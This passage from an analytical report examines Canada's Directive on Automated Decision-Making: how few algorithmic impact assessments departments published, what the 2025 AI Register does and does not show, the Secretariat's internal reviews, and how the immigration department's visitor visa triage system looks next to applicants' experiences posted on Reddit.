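Departments published very few assessments in the Directive's first years. In early 2021, nearly two years after it took effect, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported only one, from the Treasury Board itself. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* counted five for the Secretariat's review of 2022–23. Redden and McKelvey later found 18. Kaye's August 2024 article for the World Privacy Forum, *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, found 22, nearly half of them from the immigration department.

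The total has since reached at least 25 assessments, unless departments have withdrawn some. The Open Government Portal, where departments publish their results, includes a border agency assessment from November 2024. Government records from 2025 add two more, one on inspections of employers of temporary foreign workers and one on facial recognition in the passport program.

Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, who worked on AI policy at the Secretariat, offered three explanations for the low count in their review. The Directive covered only systems from after April 2020, the pandemic had forced departments to move staff and money elsewhere, and some departments may not have known about the Directive or which systems it covered. The first two could explain a low count without anyone breaking the rules, but a department that had never heard of the Directive could easily have launched a system without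 assessing it.

They also cited a briefing from Shared Services Canada, the government's IT agency, which had documented more than 300 AI projects in 2019–20. The projects were at different stages of development, and many would never have contributed to a decision about a person, so the figure can't be used to calculate how many assessments were missing.

At the time of the review, the Secretariat had not disciplined anyone under the Directive, although the government's compliance framework allows responses ranging from extra training to financial penalties for officials. Brandusescu (2025), in *Challenging Privatization in Governance by AI*, argued that Canada should make the Directive law and require ongoing monitoring, particularly where a system's use or effects change.

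Brandusescu also wanted departments to disclose every free trial of AI software, because free trials aren't subject to the checks in formal procurement. New Orleans acquired Palantir's software in much the same way. The Directive already covers trials that affect real clients, but outsiders who don't know about a trial are unlikely to notice that its assessment is missing.

### Why the AI Register gives a much larger number

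In November 2025 the federal government published its first AI Register, which lists 409 systems at 42 institutions. This count does not show that departments failed to assess more than 380 systems.

The Government of Canada (2025) described the register as an early version meant to attract feedback. Officials compiled it from existing records, including published assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to questions in Parliament. It includes some pilots and systems that departments no longer use, and some entries are incomplete.

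The register also covers uses of AI that the Directive excludes because, as the Government of Canada (2024) explained, they play no part in administrative decisions. For example, the OECD describes a Canadian government AI assistant that answers employees' questions about travel rules and expense claims. A tool like this would probably not need an assessment, because answering a question about the rules is not a decision about anyone's claim.

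*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 86% of the listed systems, or about 350, were for internal use. This makes the gap less alarming, but an internal system isn't necessarily exempt. Only employees use a program that sorts visa applications for immigration officers, but it affects the applicants and needs an assessment. So does a program that helps choose new employees. Counting the missing assessments would require checking when each system in the register began and whether it plays a part in decisions about people.

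The register might not contain enough information for this. Das and colleagues examined what all 409 entries disclosed about the technology, the procedures around it and the judgment of the officials who use it. The entries concentrated on technical capabilities and efficiency, and tended to leave out how much discretion officials kept, what training they received and how they dealt with uncertain results. The researchers concluded that the register presents AI systems as reliable tools rather than as decisions that people might contest.

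The study covered descriptions of the systems, not the systems themselves, so an office with a sparse entry may still train its staff well. The gaps may also come from the older records that officials used, most of which were made for other purposes. The government has promised a better version with regular updates.

### What the Secretariat found in its own review

Bitar and colleagues confirmed that some departments had published assessments only after their systems were running. The Secretariat had encouraged earlier publication, but the Directive didn't require it. Departments also didn't have to publish peer reviews or complete them at any particular stage, so an expert might have examined a system only after it had begun to affect people. Bitar and colleagues wanted the public to see these reviews because the people running a project also complete its assessment.

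The review found two problems with the Directive's scope. The Directive left out federal employees and job applicants, although the government had already used automated systems to shortlist candidates for executive jobs. It also referred to systems that "recommend or make" a decision, which some readers took to exclude systems with a smaller role. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had meant to include any system that could influence a decision, even one that only recognizes text in a client's documents. The Secretariat's later wording covers systems used to make a decision "or a related assessment about a client".

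Departments also had to give people a "meaningful explanation" of a decision, but the Directive never defined the term. Some departments asked the Secretariat for advice case by case, and Bitar and colleagues worried that those that read the term narrowly would tell their clients less than others would. Drawing on French law, they proposed that an explanation cover the system's role in the decision, the data it used, the criteria it applied and the output it produced.

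The six-monthly reviews of the Directive had also become an obstacle. The amendments from the first review took more than 18 months to finalize. The team was nearly always working on at least one review, which left less time to explain the Directive to departments. If the low count was partly due to departments not knowing the rules, the reviews may have contributed to it.

The 2023 amendments dealt with most of these findings. Bitar and colleagues had also noted that people cannot opt out of automated decisions, but they recommended only further research and consultation on this issue.

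The report was a consultation paper by the staff responsible for the Directive and did not represent the government's official view. It is good evidence of weaknesses in the rules, since the staff had little reason to exaggerate them. But they did not check whether departments had answered the questionnaire accurately, or whether the assessments had made any system safer.

Compliance was still a concern in the next review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). One of its aims was to "increase and verify" compliance, and the Secretariat proposed that an assistant deputy minister sign a report confirming that each system complied. A signature makes it harder for a senior official to claim ignorance. But the signer is responsible for the system, so the Secretariat would still be relying on the department's word unless it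 checked the evidence.

### How informative the published assessments are

An assessment can meet the publication rule and still give readers little information. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined a completed Canadian assessment of a tool that reads and evaluates employee reviews. The assessment contained little about why the tool might produce bad results, and nothing detailed about its training or design. The mitigation questions were about whether the department had a documented process for dealing with unexpected effects. A department can answer them without thinking about what might cause those effects.

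Deshaies told Kaye in a March 2024 interview that the assessments varied in quality but had improved over five years. IT departments had often completed the early ones, and Deshaies thought that technical staff without a background in law or human rights might not be equipped for the task. Hall said that the immigration department's assessments had improved as it brought in people from more disciplines. The Secretariat holds monthly online meetings where departments can get comments on their drafts. Departments don't have to take the advice, but Deshaies believed that the ones that took it produced better work.

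The Secretariat's 2024 proposals, which included asking departments to name the developer and describe the model, would have addressed part of the criticism. The description would help an expert see where errors might come from, though departments would still decide how much to write.

### The visitor visa system

The immigration department's system for sorting visitor visa applications from abroad has been studied most closely. The government published its assessment of the system in January 2022. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the assessment and its peer review with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

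According to the assessment, the system sorts applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible, but it never refuses anyone. Officers still check whether eligible applicants are admissible to Canada, and they make every final decision. They don't see the system's rules or its analysis of an application, so that these won't sway their judgment.

The questionnaire put the system at level II. On the question about rights and freedoms, the department chose "little to no impact", explaining that the system only sorts applications and approves eligibility. The department reported bias tests, audit trails and consultations with immigration lawyers and the Privacy Commissioner, but often noted that the supporting documents were not public. It gave little detail about which facts about an applicant the system considered, or how the group an application was sorted into affected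 the result. One reason is that only nine of the form's 65 risk questions call for a long written answer.

The peer review, by the federal government's National Research Council, gave more detail about the technology. It identified the model as a decision tree, which sorts each case through a series of simple tests that a person can follow. Refusals were a small share of past cases, and a model trained on such data can seem accurate by predicting approval for almost everyone. According to the review, the developers addressed this by training the model on only a sample of the approvals. The reviewers called the approach "excellent, simple and clear" but suggested trying more complex models as well. The department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

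The review gave the public information that the questionnaire had not covered, and led the department to explain one of its choices. But it mostly examined the modeling, and did not study how officers made decisions or how applicants fared.

To learn about applicants, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from June 2021 to September 2025 in five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada. They used software to group the posts by topic, then read and coded the relevant groups themselves. Three of the 42 groups were specifically about visitor visas. These three contained about 5% of the posts, or roughly 160, and covered refusals, delays, and when and how to apply.

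Das and colleagues described three "asymmetries" between the official account and the applicants' experience. The first, which they called epistemic, was in access to the reasons for decisions. Officials and reviewers could inspect a model that they considered transparent, while applicants compared stories to guess how much money or property was enough. In one post, a traveler wrote that a friend who needed a visa for a four-hour layover had reported having C$1,500 for it and received a refusal letter citing insufficient finances. The traveler asked, "Is this not enough?"

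The second asymmetry concerned applicants' ties to different countries. The assessment described one procedure for everybody, but applicants suspected that the department would treat them differently depending on their nationality, their travel history or the country they applied from. The assessment covered testing for gender bias but contained little about nationality or wealth.

The third, which they called temporal-relational, concerned waiting and its effects on families and work. One woman wanted her parents to visit before her baby was due in November, and worried that another refusal would hurt their future chances. People also compared their own waits with the official processing times, which one person said had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. The questionnaire treats a refusal as reversible, but a visa granted after the birth would come too late for the visit the woman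 wanted.

This evidence shows that the published documents did not contain answers to these applicants' questions. It is much weaker evidence about the sorting system. Officers make all the refusals, so the layover case raises doubts about an officer's judgment and a vague letter, not necessarily about the software. Lawyers have also blamed generic refusals on Chinook, a separate Excel-based tool that summarizes applications for officers. The posts cannot be used to separate the effects of these tools from those of staffing, the number of applications or immigration policy.

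Reddit users are also not a representative sample of visa applicants. Das and colleagues didn't treat them as one, and noted that they could not recover deleted posts, which may have included the most sensitive cases. People who had a problem probably post more often than people who didn't. The 160 posts over four years are enough to show what kinds of difficulty exist, but not how common they are.

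Das and colleagues argued that the time saved goes mainly to people with routine applications, while those with complicated cases keep waiting. This is plausible, but automation could also free officers to deal with the complicated cases sooner. The department could settle the question by publishing waiting times for each group before and after it introduced the system.

Raising the level II rating would not have solved most of the applicants' problems, even if the rating is too low. Officers already make the final decisions, as level III would require, and the rules on giving reasons for a refusal are the same at both levels. One of the questions that the Secretariat proposed in 2024 might help more. To answer it, the department would have to assess how serious the effect would be on people whom a system wrongly includes or overlooks, such as applicants whose simple applications ended up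 in the slow queue.

### Who benefits from disclosure

Published assessments have been more useful to specialists. William Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, told Kaye that the immigration department's automated systems were profoundly changing lawyers' daily work. Kaye described the department's assessments as the main public source of information on the systems that affect Tao's clients. Tao had criticized the assessment process, but he was surprised in 2024 when the department also published its Gender-based Analysis Plus for a tool that helps process applications to an international youth work program. He called the publication "unheard of in terms of public disclosure", as lawyers had previously requested such documents with little success.

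Tao and other lawyers learned from this document that travel history, country of origin and requests for medical information affected how the tool categorized applicants. The tool is separate from the visitor visa system, but the finding suggests that the Reddit users' theories about nationality and travel history were reasonable. The finding came from an extra document rather than from the questionnaire's standard answers. A lawyer can use this information to prepare a client's application or question a decision, but an applicant without a lawyer benefits only if someone passes it on.

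Tao hoped that the department would disclose more. The keywords in its August 2025 record for the passport program's facial recognition system on the Government of Canada portal include "GBA Plus" and "Peer Review", which suggests that the department published at least some information about both.
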